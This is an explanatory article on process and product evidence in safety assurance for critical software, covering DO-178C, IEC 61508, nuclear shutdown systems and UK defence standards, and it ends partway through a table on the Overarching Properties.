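# Process Evidence and Product Evidence in Safety Assurance

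## What process evidence and product evidence are

Safety assurance means giving sound reasons to believe that a system is safe enough to use. Regulators ask for such reasons before an airliner carries passengers or a nuclear plant starts up. Process evidence is about how people built the system, including the methods they used, the standards they followed, and their training and experience. Product evidence is about the finished system, including its behaviour in tests and its record in service. People have disagreed for decades about how much weight each deserves.

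The dispute is mostly about software. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick from the records of many similar valves and from knowledge of how metal corrodes and wears. A program does not wear out, and it often does a job that no earlier program did, so comparable records are scarce. Yet the usual target for the worst failures on a passenger aircraft is one in a billion flight hours, which is far more hours than anyone can observe before the aircraft enters service.

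### Claims, arguments and evidence

Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that all safety certification ultimately means examining an argument that evidence justifies certain claims. A claim is a statement about the system that could be false, evidence is the recorded facts offered to support it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study by a US expert committee, gives the example of a machine that emits radiation and must not harm people. The developers turn this overall goal into a narrower claim, that the radiation will never exceed a stated intensity, and support it with extensive tests of a mechanical interlock that limits the beam.

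Besides the tests, someone must give a reason to think that limiting the beam's intensity is enough to prevent harm, since a weak beam left on too long can also injure a patient. An assurance argument is a reasoned case of this kind, which uses claims and evidence to support the conclusion that a system has a stated property, such as acceptable safety.

Typical process evidence includes the developers' qualifications, records showing that programmers followed a coding standard, and the minutes of design reviews. Typical product evidence includes test results, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, and the system's operating record.

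A single document can contain both process evidence and product evidence. Suppose engineers simulate 2,000 emergencies, feed them to the software that shuts down a reactor, and report that it acted correctly every time. The 2,000 results are product evidence. The report will normally also give the software version and the testers' names, which are process evidence and affect how much weight the results deserve. If the team tested version 2.3 but the plant received version 2.4, the results describe a different program. If the designers wrote the tests themselves, they may have left out the same conditions they overlooked in the design.

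In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) list questions of this sort for any set of test results: Were the testers independent of the designers? Did they choose and run the tests systematically? Does each safety requirement trace to a test? Did the tests run on the final code and the target computer? The answers are backing evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence can be trusted.

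Official categories do not always match the distinction between process and product evidence. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a two-part case for computer-based safety systems, which *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) divides into "production excellence" and "independent confidence building". Although the names suggest process and product, production excellence includes a programme of tests covering every system function, and independent confidence building includes a check of the design and production processes as well as a thorough analysis of the final software. Whether an item is process or product evidence depends on the fact it establishes, not on the heading it appears under.

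### Systematic faults, uncertain failures

Hardware components often fail at random, through physical causes such as corrosion and wear, but software failures are systematic. They happen because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code. The resulting fault is in every copy from the day of delivery and produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur.

Such a fault contributed to an accident at Warsaw airport in September 1993, which the National Research Council committee discusses. An Airbus A320 landed in heavy wind and aquaplaned. Its software kept reverse thrust disabled until both the left and right landing gear were compressed, which was the designers' test for whether the aircraft was on the ground. Nine seconds passed before reverse thrust became available, and the aircraft overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software met its specification,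 but the designers had wrongly assumed that an aircraft on the ground always compresses both landing gear.

Engineers often duplicate components and interpolate between test results, but both methods are much less effective against faults like this. A second pump protects against the breakdown of the first, but a second computer running the same program has the same fault and will fail in the same conditions. A beam that holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes will also hold fifteen, but a program that handles the inputs 10 and 20 correctly may still fail on 15, so engineers cannot safely assume that it works between the tested values.

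The word "systematic" can suggest that probability has no place here, and some engineers have drawn that conclusion. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the terminology very misleading. It describes the mechanism by which a fault becomes a failure: a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. What matters to the people relying on the system is when such an input will next turn up, and that depends on a world nobody controls. The logic of the A320 was the same on every landing, while the wind and the water on the runway were not. So it makes sense to ask how probable a software failure is, even though nothing inside the program is random. (In practice the determinism is often hard to see as well. Some failures depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing, and engineers struggle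 to reproduce them.)

A program's reliability is defined only for a given operational profile, which is the mix and frequency of conditions the program meets in use. Littlewood points out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that there is no method for converting reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another.

### Two measures and a shutdown function

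Engineers express these probabilities in two main ways. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that a system fails the next time it has to act. It suits a system that stands idle until something else goes wrong. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. A failure rate per hour suits a system that controls something dangerous all the time, such as the flight controls of an aircraft. The paper suggests that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour for flight controls, because their dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

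One device may also need separate failure-rate limits for different kinds of failure. The National Research Council committee imagines a railway signal that is allowed to wrongly show "stop" once in 10,000 hours, which only delays trains, but to wrongly show "go" only once in 100 million hours.

One example is a software-based function, called the shutdown function here, that must shut down a plant when conditions become dangerous. It may fail on at most one demand in 1,000, so its required pfd is 10⁻³ or lower. According to Littlewood, the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, had the same requirement. A pfd of 10⁻³ is close to the limit of what British regulators will accept, since ONR regards 10⁻⁴ as the lowest pfd that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques.

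The risk to the public from a given probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends on how often demands occur. At ten demands a year, a shutdown function that just meets a pfd target of 1 in 1,000 will fail about once a century. At a hundred demands a year, the same software will fail about once a decade. If it was judged safe enough on the assumption of ten demands a year, that assumption no longer holds, even though the program has not changed.

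### The SIL and DAL scales

Standards sort safety functions into grades, so that effort goes where failure would matter most. IEC 61508, an international standard used across many industries, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function has a higher SIL the more a plant relies on it to reduce risk. Each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities and a set of recommended development methods.

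| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns roughly match for a function with one demand a year. A year has nearly 10⁴ hours, so a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is about 10⁻⁴ per year. A function with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and one demand a year has the same yearly chance of failure. The shutdown function, with a pfd of 10⁻³, is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

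In aviation, safety engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or misbehaved. Such an event is called a failure condition, and the severity of its consequences sets both its tolerable probability and the development assurance level (DAL) for the software involved. The probabilities below come from the current US guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

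| DAL | Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
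| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement |

The levels come from DO-178B, the guidelines for airborne software issued in 1992 and supplemented by DO-178C in 2012. Developers must meet more objectives at the higher levels (28 at Level D, 66 at Level A). The probabilities in the table are targets for the failure conditions, while the DAL determines how much care the developers must take and document. Developing software to Level A therefore does not establish that it fails less than once in a billion hours. DO-178B states, in a passage that Habli and colleagues quote, that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

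The figure of 10⁻⁹ has a simple origin. Regulators wanted catastrophic failure conditions to be so unlikely that nobody would expect one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. Rushby turns this into a number as follows. Suppose that there are 100 aircraft of the type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours.

Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems, and that each system has 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which makes 100 conditions in all. To keep the expected number of catastrophes over the life of the fleet down to one, each condition may occur at a rate of at most

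1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The calculation still gives one expected catastrophe, so the conditions must on average occur less often than this for the fleet to be likely to avoid one. The result is also sensitive to the inputs. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a single critical system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once. Some modern types have fleets of thousands of aircraft, which fly more hours and stay in service longer than the original calculation assumed, but the target has not changed.

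The FAA's history gives a different derivation of the same number. In the 1960s, British authorities certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Later they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally, giving 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Because the number rests on a rough accident rate and a guess, the FAA treats it as an aid to engineering judgement. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen, and no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable it seems.

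### Integrity and assurance

Habli and colleagues distinguish integrity from assurance. Integrity is how rarely the system fails, and assurance is how much confidence in the system we can justify. Integrity involves chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty), such as whether the shutdown function will mishandle the next demand. Assurance involves the limits of our knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), such as whether the pfd really is as low as 10⁻³. A shutdown program with no faults would have perfect integrity, but without tests, analysis or records, nobody would be justified in relying on it.

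Habli and colleagues show the difference with the software of an air-to-air missile, which must not cause a premature launch. If the designers use two interlock components, written differently so that they are unlikely to share a fault, a premature launch becomes less likely, which is a gain in integrity. If engineers then test one of the components and find nothing wrong, the missile's safety doesn't change, but the engineers have better grounds for trusting it.

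In the practice of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), operators justifying a safety system must support its probability of failure on demand (pfd) at 95 to 99% confidence, but in risk models of the whole plant they usually enter a best estimate, at 50% confidence. A pfd of 10⁻³ claimed at 50% confidence represents the same integrity as one claimed at 99%, but with much less assurance.

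Process evidence is hard to place in this scheme. Careful methods may well prevent faults and so raise integrity, but an assessor who knows only that the developers used them still has to decide what failure rate this supports, and with how much confidence. Habli and colleagues see a "large inductive gap" between a sound process and a required failure rate.

### Three positions

DO-178B and the software requirements of IEC 61508 are based on the view that assessors should rely chiefly on a disciplined development process, stricter where failure would be worse, because nobody can measure the lowest failure rates before a system enters service. Critics, including the National Research Council committee, reply that an organisation with an excellent process can still produce a seriously flawed program, so the case for safety needs direct evidence about the system. Habli and colleagues hold that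 the safety claim should rest on product evidence, and that process evidence is mainly useful for showing why the tests and analyses can be trusted.

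## The case for relying on the development process

People who rely on the development process agree that the finished program is what matters. But nobody can measure the lowest failure rates in advance, so they ask developers to do the work that experience has linked with safe software, and auditors check that the developers did it. Their main example is airliner software, which developers write under DO-178C.

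### From hazards to objectives

DO-178C comes from RTCA, a US organisation whose volunteer committees write guidelines for aviation. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) makes it one accepted way to show that airborne software complies with the regulations. A company may use another method if it ensures equally safe software and EASA approves it.

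The work starts with the hazard assessment that sets the DAL, before anyone writes software. Safety engineers change the aircraft's design to remove hazards or make them rarer, perhaps by adding a backup, then repeat the analysis. Eventually they reach components, including software, that they don't break down further for safety analysis. They write requirements for each one and assign its DAL. The software developers must then implement those requirements correctly.

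The DAL determines which objectives the developers must meet. An objective is a result, such as source code that complies with the detailed requirements. DO-178C also describes activities that would achieve each result, but developers may propose other activities. In the table below, the totals for DO-178C come from Rushby's *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance* (2017). The last column draws mainly on *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA.

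| DAL | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | Main additions at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 28 | 26 | Show that the software requirements follow from the system requirements and that the finished code meets them |
| C | 57 | 62 | Check the detailed design and the source code; run every statement in tests |
| B | 65 | 69 | Have independent people make many of the checks; test every decision both ways |
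| A | 66 | 71 | Make more of the checks independent; test each condition within a decision |

The Level A test requirement is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For example, the A320's rule at Warsaw allowed reverse thrust only if both the left and the right landing gear were compressed. To test both outcomes, developers need one case where the rule allows reverse thrust and one where it blocks it. For MC/DC, they need three cases (both compressed, only the left, only the right) to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Code that follows the rule passes all three, even though the rule was a mistake.

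Developers must derive these tests from the requirements but measure the coverage on the code. In Rushby's view, this is meant to make the testing thorough, to force developers to write requirements as detailed as the branches of the code, and to expose code that no requirement calls for, which might run unexpectedly in service.

Independence means that someone outside the development team does the check, because that person is less likely to share the team's oversights. At Level B, for instance, an independent person must confirm that the source code complies with the detailed requirements.

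Auditors follow the work through records such as plans, requirements, reviews and test results. EASA expects companies to submit some of these and provide any others on request. In the United States, much of the checking falls to designated engineering representatives, whom the FAA approves but the companies employ. They review the project at set stages. Rushby concedes that this can look like a conflict of interest, but notes the argument that these engineers know the system better than outsiders would and that the arrangement lets more people do the checking.

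Much of this work yields product evidence, such as the results of tests on the target computer. DO-178C is still a process standard, because approval depends on whether the developers met its objectives and not on a measured failure rate.

### Recommended techniques in IEC 61508-3

IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, lists techniques for each SIL. For the most critical software, it highly recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to specify software and prove properties of it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) states that the standard also highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 systems.

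A company can easily satisfy a list of techniques while applying them badly. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on how to improve the standard, describes a company that gives the formal proof to a summer intern who wants to learn the proof software. The intern may have misunderstood the requirements, or the developers may have changed the design afterwards. The company has used a highly recommended technique, but an assessor has learned little about the program. The chapter recommends requiring definite results, such as a proof that the design meets its requirements. DO-178C has less of this problem because its objectives already describe results, though an assessor must still judge the quality of the evidence for each one.

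### Reasons for trusting the process

Supporters of relying on the development process argue that if no trustworthy measure of reliability is available, it is better to insist on good development work than to accept a bad number. According to a table from IEC 61508-7 that Daniels and Tudor reproduce, qualifying for SIL 4 in continuous use with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of operation without failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. The committee behind DO-178C also looked at published methods for predicting reliability from development data, such as the rate at which developers find defects. It gave no guidance on them because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

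This reason is weaker when the target is modest, because engineers can run the number of tests required. For SIL 2, the same table lists only 3,000 failure-free demands, which is enough to support the shutdown function's pfd of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence.

Standards also pass on what engineers have learned from accidents. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces the practice to the nineteenth century. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Britain then required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. British deaths from steam boiler explosions fell from 636 in the ten years from 1866 to 185 in the ten years from 1886, although working pressures had risen a great deal. An 1899 assessment credited better design, operation and technology, including the drilling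 of rivet holes instead of punching them. The figures cannot separate the effect of written rules from that of general progress, but the change in how rivet holes were made shows how even a small lesson can become common practice.

DO-178 developed in a similar way. Until the late 1970s, engineers assessed aircraft software like any other component. Then it became complex enough that they worried about design errors. RTCA issued the first version in 1982 and revised it in 1985 and 1992 as users found weaknesses. By the next revision, users were largely satisfied. Pothon (2012) reports in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that the revisers thought DO-178B had the right balance of effort and confidence, and set out to update it "without raising the bar".

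Supporters also value having a common minimum standard. Many people with different interests have examined an industry standard, whereas a company that writes its own safety argument may show it only to the regulator. Rushby worries that a few reviewers will not overcome confirmation bias, the tendency to look for reasons why a favoured conclusion is right. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, which an independent review found worthless after a Nimrod crashed in 2006.

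Assessors can still reach different judgements under a common standard. Companies report that some assessors demand much more than others under DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon suspect this is partly because the document is unclear about how developers must show that their records are complete and correct. A general standard can also require too much in one area and too little in another. Rushby points out that where it requires too little, the problem may go unnoticed because developers only have to satisfy the standard.

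### The airliner record

The most persuasive evidence for the process view is the safety of airliners. Daniels and Tudor report that, as of 2022, nobody had attributed a hull loss in passenger service to a failure of software developed under DO-178B or DO-178C to implement its requirements correctly. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond repair. By then, developers had used the standard for nearly 30 years, and about 27,000 commercial jets were in service. Software has also prevented accidents. Rushby credits software-based warning systems with largely ending crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

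Daniels and Tudor, who both work for companies in the field, word their statement carefully. It does not cover accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, or failures that did not cause a hull loss. Rushby (2006), in *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?*, describes one such failure on an Airbus A340 in February 2005. Two computers monitored the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to control the output. Both had faults, and the one the system selected as healthier could not send any output. The backup systems did not take over, because the computers had not indicated that both had failed, and the flight became a fuel emergency.

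Rushby reasons that the software involved in such incidents must have flown far less than a billion hours, so the failure rate of recent aircraft software may be around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. The comparison with the 10⁻⁹ target is rough because that target applies to catastrophic failure conditions, and these incidents were less serious. Still, the absence of crashes does not show that Level A software fails less often than once in a billion hours.

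Daniels and Tudor argue that decades of service show that meeting the objectives has been enough. But that record covers programs already in use on aircraft. To apply it to a new program, a regulator needs some reason to think that meeting the objectives made the earlier programs safe.

### The argument implicit in DO-178C

DO-178C does not state such a reason explicitly. Between 2012 and 2018, Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implied by its objectives. They kept to the document's wording and guessed as little as possible about what the committee meant.

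At Level D, the claim that the software is correct supports the conclusion that it performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Correctness here means that the high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, correctly carry over the system requirements assigned to the software, and that the executable code correctly implements the high-level requirements.

Correct software is safe only if its requirements are, so the argument assumes that safety engineers outside the software team make sure the requirements cover everything needed for safety. For example, the requirements for a fuel system might limit the difference in weight between the two wings, and the software team turns this into a rule for opening a valve. The team also decides that, after a power interruption, the software will close every valve until it has read the gauges again. The original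 requirements don't call for this, and it might starve an engine of fuel. Such an addition is a "derived requirement", and the developers must report it to the safety engineers, who assess the danger. Holloway and Graydon think that some critics of DO-178C have overlooked this link with safety analysis.

A second argument is about how much confidence the first deserves. It draws on objectives for planning, version control, quality assurance and checks on the testing, much of which is backing evidence.

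Stricter levels add to both arguments, but mostly to the confidence argument. From Level C upwards, developers must write detailed requirements, and Holloway and Graydon place even these under confidence, a choice that several DO-178C experts supported. Every difference between Level B and Level A concerns confidence.

The reconstruction is weakest where the objectives should connect to the conclusion. In many places Holloway and Graydon could find no reason why a set of objectives is sufficient, so they wrote only that meeting them is sufficient. The revision committee had meant to write a rationale for each objective early on. According to Pothon, the text came too late to help settle the debates, and it went into a companion document. Holloway and Graydon consulted that document and still found gaps. The committee's members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but disagreed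 about why, and even more about why an objective belonged at a particular level.

The missing reasons make it harder to introduce better methods. A company that wants to replace MC/DC testing with mathematical proof must show that the proof serves the same purpose. If the company thinks thorough testing is the only purpose, it may lose the other two benefits, which are detailed requirements and the discovery of unused code.

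### Rushby's puzzle

Regulators require catastrophic failure conditions (Level A) to be a hundred times rarer than hazardous ones (Level B). To move from Level B to Level A, developers meet two more objectives and make more of their checks independent. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is unclear why these additions should make failures a hundred times rarer.

The objectives are about correctness, and there is no obvious way to convert correctness into a failure rate. A single fault may cause a failure every week or once in a thousand years. Another successful review makes it more likely that the program is correct, but an assessor cannot infer from it how often the program will fail if it is incorrect.

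Regulators use the DAL to decide which functions a program may control, even though DO-178C explicitly disclaims a failure rate and supporters can say they never promised one. When regulators accept Level A software for a function whose failure would be catastrophic, they treat the extra work required for Level A as if it made such failures rare enough. One proposed justification is that more checking raises the probability that the software has no dangerous faults at all.

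Regulators do not always trust the process on its own. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA said at a meeting that it would not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared fault that disables all the flight controls. They object that EASA based this position on a draft document it never formally issued.

Rushby sums up the critics' complaint as "we'll show how hard we've tried", and in 2006 he saw little evidence that doing more of the required checks produces better software. Comparisons of software developed to different levels can help answer that question, but the airliner record alone cannot settle it, because other features of aviation may explain that record.

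Rushby suggests several reasons why relying on the development process may work for aircraft software. Few companies build aircraft systems, and most of them have long experience and a safety culture, so they are likely to follow the intent of the standard as well as its wording. Passenger aircraft are much alike, and major changes come 10 or 20 years apart, which leaves time for the slow work of revising standards. Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers, so fewer problems are missed where one company's system meets another's. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft extensively, although software developers take no credit for those tests under DO-178B.

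DO-178C may still contribute a great deal. But airliner software has generally benefited from both the standard and these other conditions, and companies do not publish the internal data that might separate their effects. Rushby concluded that the approach seems to work rather well, but nobody knows exactly how well or why.

Outsourcing could provide a test of what is responsible for the safety record. Rushby reported that manufacturers were sending much of their software work to companies with no tradition of safety culture, and were supervising them less closely than before. Under these conditions, safety should hold up if the record is mainly due to the objectives, but get worse if it is mainly due to culture and supervision. The absence of hull losses up to 2022 is mildly reassuring, but hull losses are so rare that software could deteriorate for years before one occurred.

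Other industries have more reason for caution, since they can adopt DO-178C without aviation's safety engineers, experienced suppliers or close supervision. Holloway and Graydon warn in particular against adopting the standard on its own where software developers write their own requirements. The developers could meet every objective and correctly implement requirements that no safety engineer had examined.

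## The case for direct evidence about the product

If nobody can explain why a development process has produced safe software, an assessor has little basis for expecting it to do so again. Critics therefore want developers to state exactly what the delivered system will do and to support each statement with evidence about that system. McDermid (2001) discussed the advantages of this approach in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* and questioned whether developing software to stricter levels reduces risk.

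The National Research Council committee compares software with factory goods. A company that makes bolts can test a sample, work out how good its production process is, and so judge the bolts it didn't test. This works only for large numbers of nearly identical items, and software developers rarely make the same program twice. The committee accepts that a better process can lead to better software, but considers the correlation too weak to be evidence that a particular program is dependable.

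Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, writes that there is hardly any data to establish a correlation between development techniques and dependable software. US officials record every fatal car crash, about 40,000 a year, so researchers can compare the risks of different designs. Nobody keeps similar records of software failures. Jackson accepts that with enough data, the use of a particular technique might one day be good evidence in itself.

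### Baby walkers and pacemakers

*On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010) compares the rules for baby walkers with those for pacemakers. A US standard describes specific tests for baby walkers, such as measuring the force that tips one over when it hits an obstacle. Regulators can run these tests themselves and are very unlikely to inspect the manufacturer's development process. For a pacemaker, regulators rely on general standards for developing software of any kind, which Wassyng and colleagues liken to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone.

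Product tests can also miss the main danger. The first tests of baby walkers measured the stability of a stationary walker, which doesn't help predict whether it will fall down stairs. Later versions added tests of moving walkers. Canada eventually banned all baby walkers because its health ministry concluded that they probably didn't work and that even a good product standard might not make them safe.

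The comparison is a good argument for standards that list the dangers of a specific product and require evidence about each one. It is a weaker argument for relying on tests, because engineers can learn much more about a walker than about a program from a few tests. Wassyng and colleagues see this as one reason software engineers turned to process evidence. No number of tests seemed to be enough, so engineers added other kinds of support and hoped that the combination would be. A process is also easier to evaluate, since engineers do not agree on what to measure in a program.

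### Claims, assumptions and evidence

The National Research Council committee requires explicit claims, evidence and expertise. A claim should state the property that the system will have, the conditions it depends on and, preferably, a figure for how reliably the property will hold. The evidence will usually combine tests with analysis. The committee doesn't prescribe development methods, so developers need the expertise to choose them well. They should depart from best practice only for good reason.

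Jackson recommends stating claims in terms of the physical world. For a radiotherapy machine, the claim should be about the dose the patient receives, not the beam settings the software calculates. Jackson thinks the designers of the A320 that crashed at Warsaw might have noticed their mistake if they had written the requirement in terms of the aircraft being on the ground, instead of the signals they used to detect this.

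Developers can save effort by limiting the number of critical claims. An online shop can occasionally show the wrong advertisement, but it must never charge the wrong amount. If the billing code is well separated from everything else, only that code needs strong evidence.

Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, classify evidence by what it contributes to a claim:

| Kind of evidence | What it contributes | Example |
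|---|---|---|
| Direct | Shows that the software meets a safety requirement | Analysis of the longest time a calculation can take |
| Backing | Shows that the direct evidence is sound | Records showing that competent engineers analysed the delivered version |
| Reinforcement | Helps to extend direct evidence to a stricter requirement | Safety records of systems already in service |

Most claims need both direct and backing evidence, and they need reinforcement only when the two together are too weak. An assessor should also check how much of the claim the evidence covers. If a program depends on four hardware resources and an analysis covers two of them, the coverage is 50%. A second analysis of two resources may not raise the coverage to 100%, because they may be the same two.

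Weaver and colleagues would replace SILs and DALs with a simpler rule requiring at least two independent items of evidence for every safety-critical claim. Running a program and analysing its code without running it provide conceptually independent evidence. Running the same tests on two computers provides less independence, and if two analyses rely on the same diagram of the program, an error in the diagram can make both wrong. Developers could apply the rule to existing or off-the-shelf software not written to a safety standard. Weaver and colleagues presented the rule as a proposal that still needed validation.

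### A case for the shutdown function

Suppose the shutdown function protects a vessel that can withstand 200 bar. The developers claim that the function will keep the pressure below 200 bar, failing on at most one demand in 1,000. Three sensors measure the pressure. When at least two of them read 150 bar or more, the program must command a switch to cut off the heating, and the heating must stop within two seconds.

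The claim depends on three assumptions about the plant:

- At least two sensors are working, and they read no more than 5 bar too low.
- The pressure rises by no more than 10 bar per second while the heating is on.
- It rises by no more than another 20 bar after the heating stops.

In the worst case, the real pressure is 155 bar when the second sensor reads 150. The highest pressure is then

155 + (2 × 10) + 20 = 195 bar.

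Every number in this calculation needs evidence. Calibration records can support the sensor error, while physical analysis and trials at the plant can support the two limits on the pressure rise. For the two-second limit, engineers can measure how long the switch takes and analyse how long the program can take to send its command. Weaver and colleagues divide the causes of a late response into three groups. The program's calculation may be slow, the inputs may arrive late, or the computer may not run the program when it should. Analysing only the program's calculation therefore leaves the other two groups unexamined.

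The developers also test the complete function on the real hardware, using a realistic mix of emergencies. As the previous section explained, 3,000 demands without a failure would support the required pfd at 95% confidence. These tests may also reveal mistakes in the analysis, such as an overlooked delay. The developers also need records showing that they analysed and tested the version installed at the plant.

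### What a proof of the code establishes

Tests can cover only some of the possible sensor readings, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. The developers might prove that whenever at least two readings are 150 bar or more, the program sends the command to cut off the heating. This would rule out a fault that appears only with some rare combination of readings.

The proof does not show that 150 bar is the right threshold. If the pressure can actually rise by 13 bar per second, it may reach 155 + (2 × 13) + 20 = 201 bar, and the vessel could burst even though the program did what the developers had proved it would do.

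A proof also depends on assumptions about the computer. Jackson gives the example of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Programmers had relied for years on a version with a published proof when Joshua Bloch investigated a bug in his own code, which used the same method. To find the middle of the list, the program added two positions and halved the result. With a very long list, the sum could exceed the largest number the computer could store. The proof was valid only if this never happened, which was a reasonable assumption when computers had too little memory for such lists.

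Canadian regulators used proofs to assess real shutdown software in 1988, while deciding whether to license the Darlington nuclear power station. The station's shutdown system was the first in Canada to use software. According to Wassyng and colleagues, the computer scientist David Parnas advised the regulators to require formal proofs alongside other checks. The operator eventually delivered more than twenty large binders of proofs for the station's two shutdown systems. The regulators granted the licence but ordered a complete redesign to make the software easier to maintain.

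For the redesign, the developers wrote the requirements and the design as tables of mathematical functions. Nuclear engineers could read these tables, and software tools converted them into input for a proof assistant, a program that helps people construct and check proofs. The second round of licensing went much more smoothly. Wassyng and colleagues credit this largely to the operator, which had asked the regulator to comment in advance on the evidence it planned to deliver.

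The regulators had good reason to care about maintenance. The National Research Council committee cites a study of 3,140 US medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those, developers had introduced the defect in a later change to the software. A proof about one version does not automatically apply to the next, so developers must redo the affected parts of the proof after a change.

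Even a perfect proof of the code may address only a small part of the risk. Jackson cites Donald MacKenzie's analysis of fatal accidents attributed to software, which identified coding errors as the cause of only 3%. Problems with requirements and usability were far more common. The figure may be low partly because developers already take care over code. Jackson also notes that coding errors cause a much larger share of security failures.

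### Defence Standard 00-56

Britain's Ministry of Defence gave suppliers considerable freedom to choose their evidence. It had issued two interim standards in 1991, 00-55 for safety-critical software and 00-56 for hazard analysis, and it declared 00-55 obsolete in 2005. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes how 00-56 Issue 4, published in 2007, required suppliers to present a structured argument, supported by diverse evidence, that a system was safe for a defined purpose in a defined environment.

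The MOD later reversed part of this change by bringing back 00-55, because it wanted more clarity and consistency in its purchasing. People had expected 00-56 to explain how to develop and buy safety-related software, but *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) reports that such guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts. Although obsolete, 00-55 had remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards.

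The two standards are now used together. The MOD published a new edition of 00-55, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems*, in 2021 and Issue 8 of 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, in 2023. The return of 00-55 suggests that buyers and suppliers found it hard to work from general goals alone, but it is not evidence that the equipment they approved under Issue 4 was less safe.

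Accepting only process evidence may exclude some technical solutions, according to *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* (Standish, 2020), a thesis sponsored by the British government's defence laboratory. On several defence projects, Standish applied a method for combining diverse evidence and concluded that it could achieve a level of compliance equivalent to that of a full process-based approach. Standish acknowledges that diverse evidence can be harder to measure.

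Civil air traffic control has a similar standard, SW01, which drew on an early version of Weaver and colleagues' ideas. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, knew of no other published standard for safety-critical software that followed the National Research Council's approach. Thomas favours this approach because it makes the people who create a hazard responsible for controlling it, so they cannot excuse an accident by pointing out that they followed the prescribed steps.

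### Overarching Properties

In the United States, the FAA and NASA have worked with industry on a more general alternative to existing aviation standards. A working group started in 2015 to reduce the many objectives in those standards to a few essential ones, and NASA published the result in 2019 as the Overarching Properties. To gain approval, an applicant would show that a product has all three:

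| Property | What the applicant must show | Example for the shutdown function |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the intended behaviour is correct and complete, given what stakeholders, safety and the regulations require | Stopping the heating within two seconds of the 150 bar readings is enough to protect the vessel |
| Correctness | The implementation correctly follows that description under foreseeable operating conditions | The heating does stop within two seconds of those readings |
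| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact on safety | A leftover diagnostic routine cannot delay the command |

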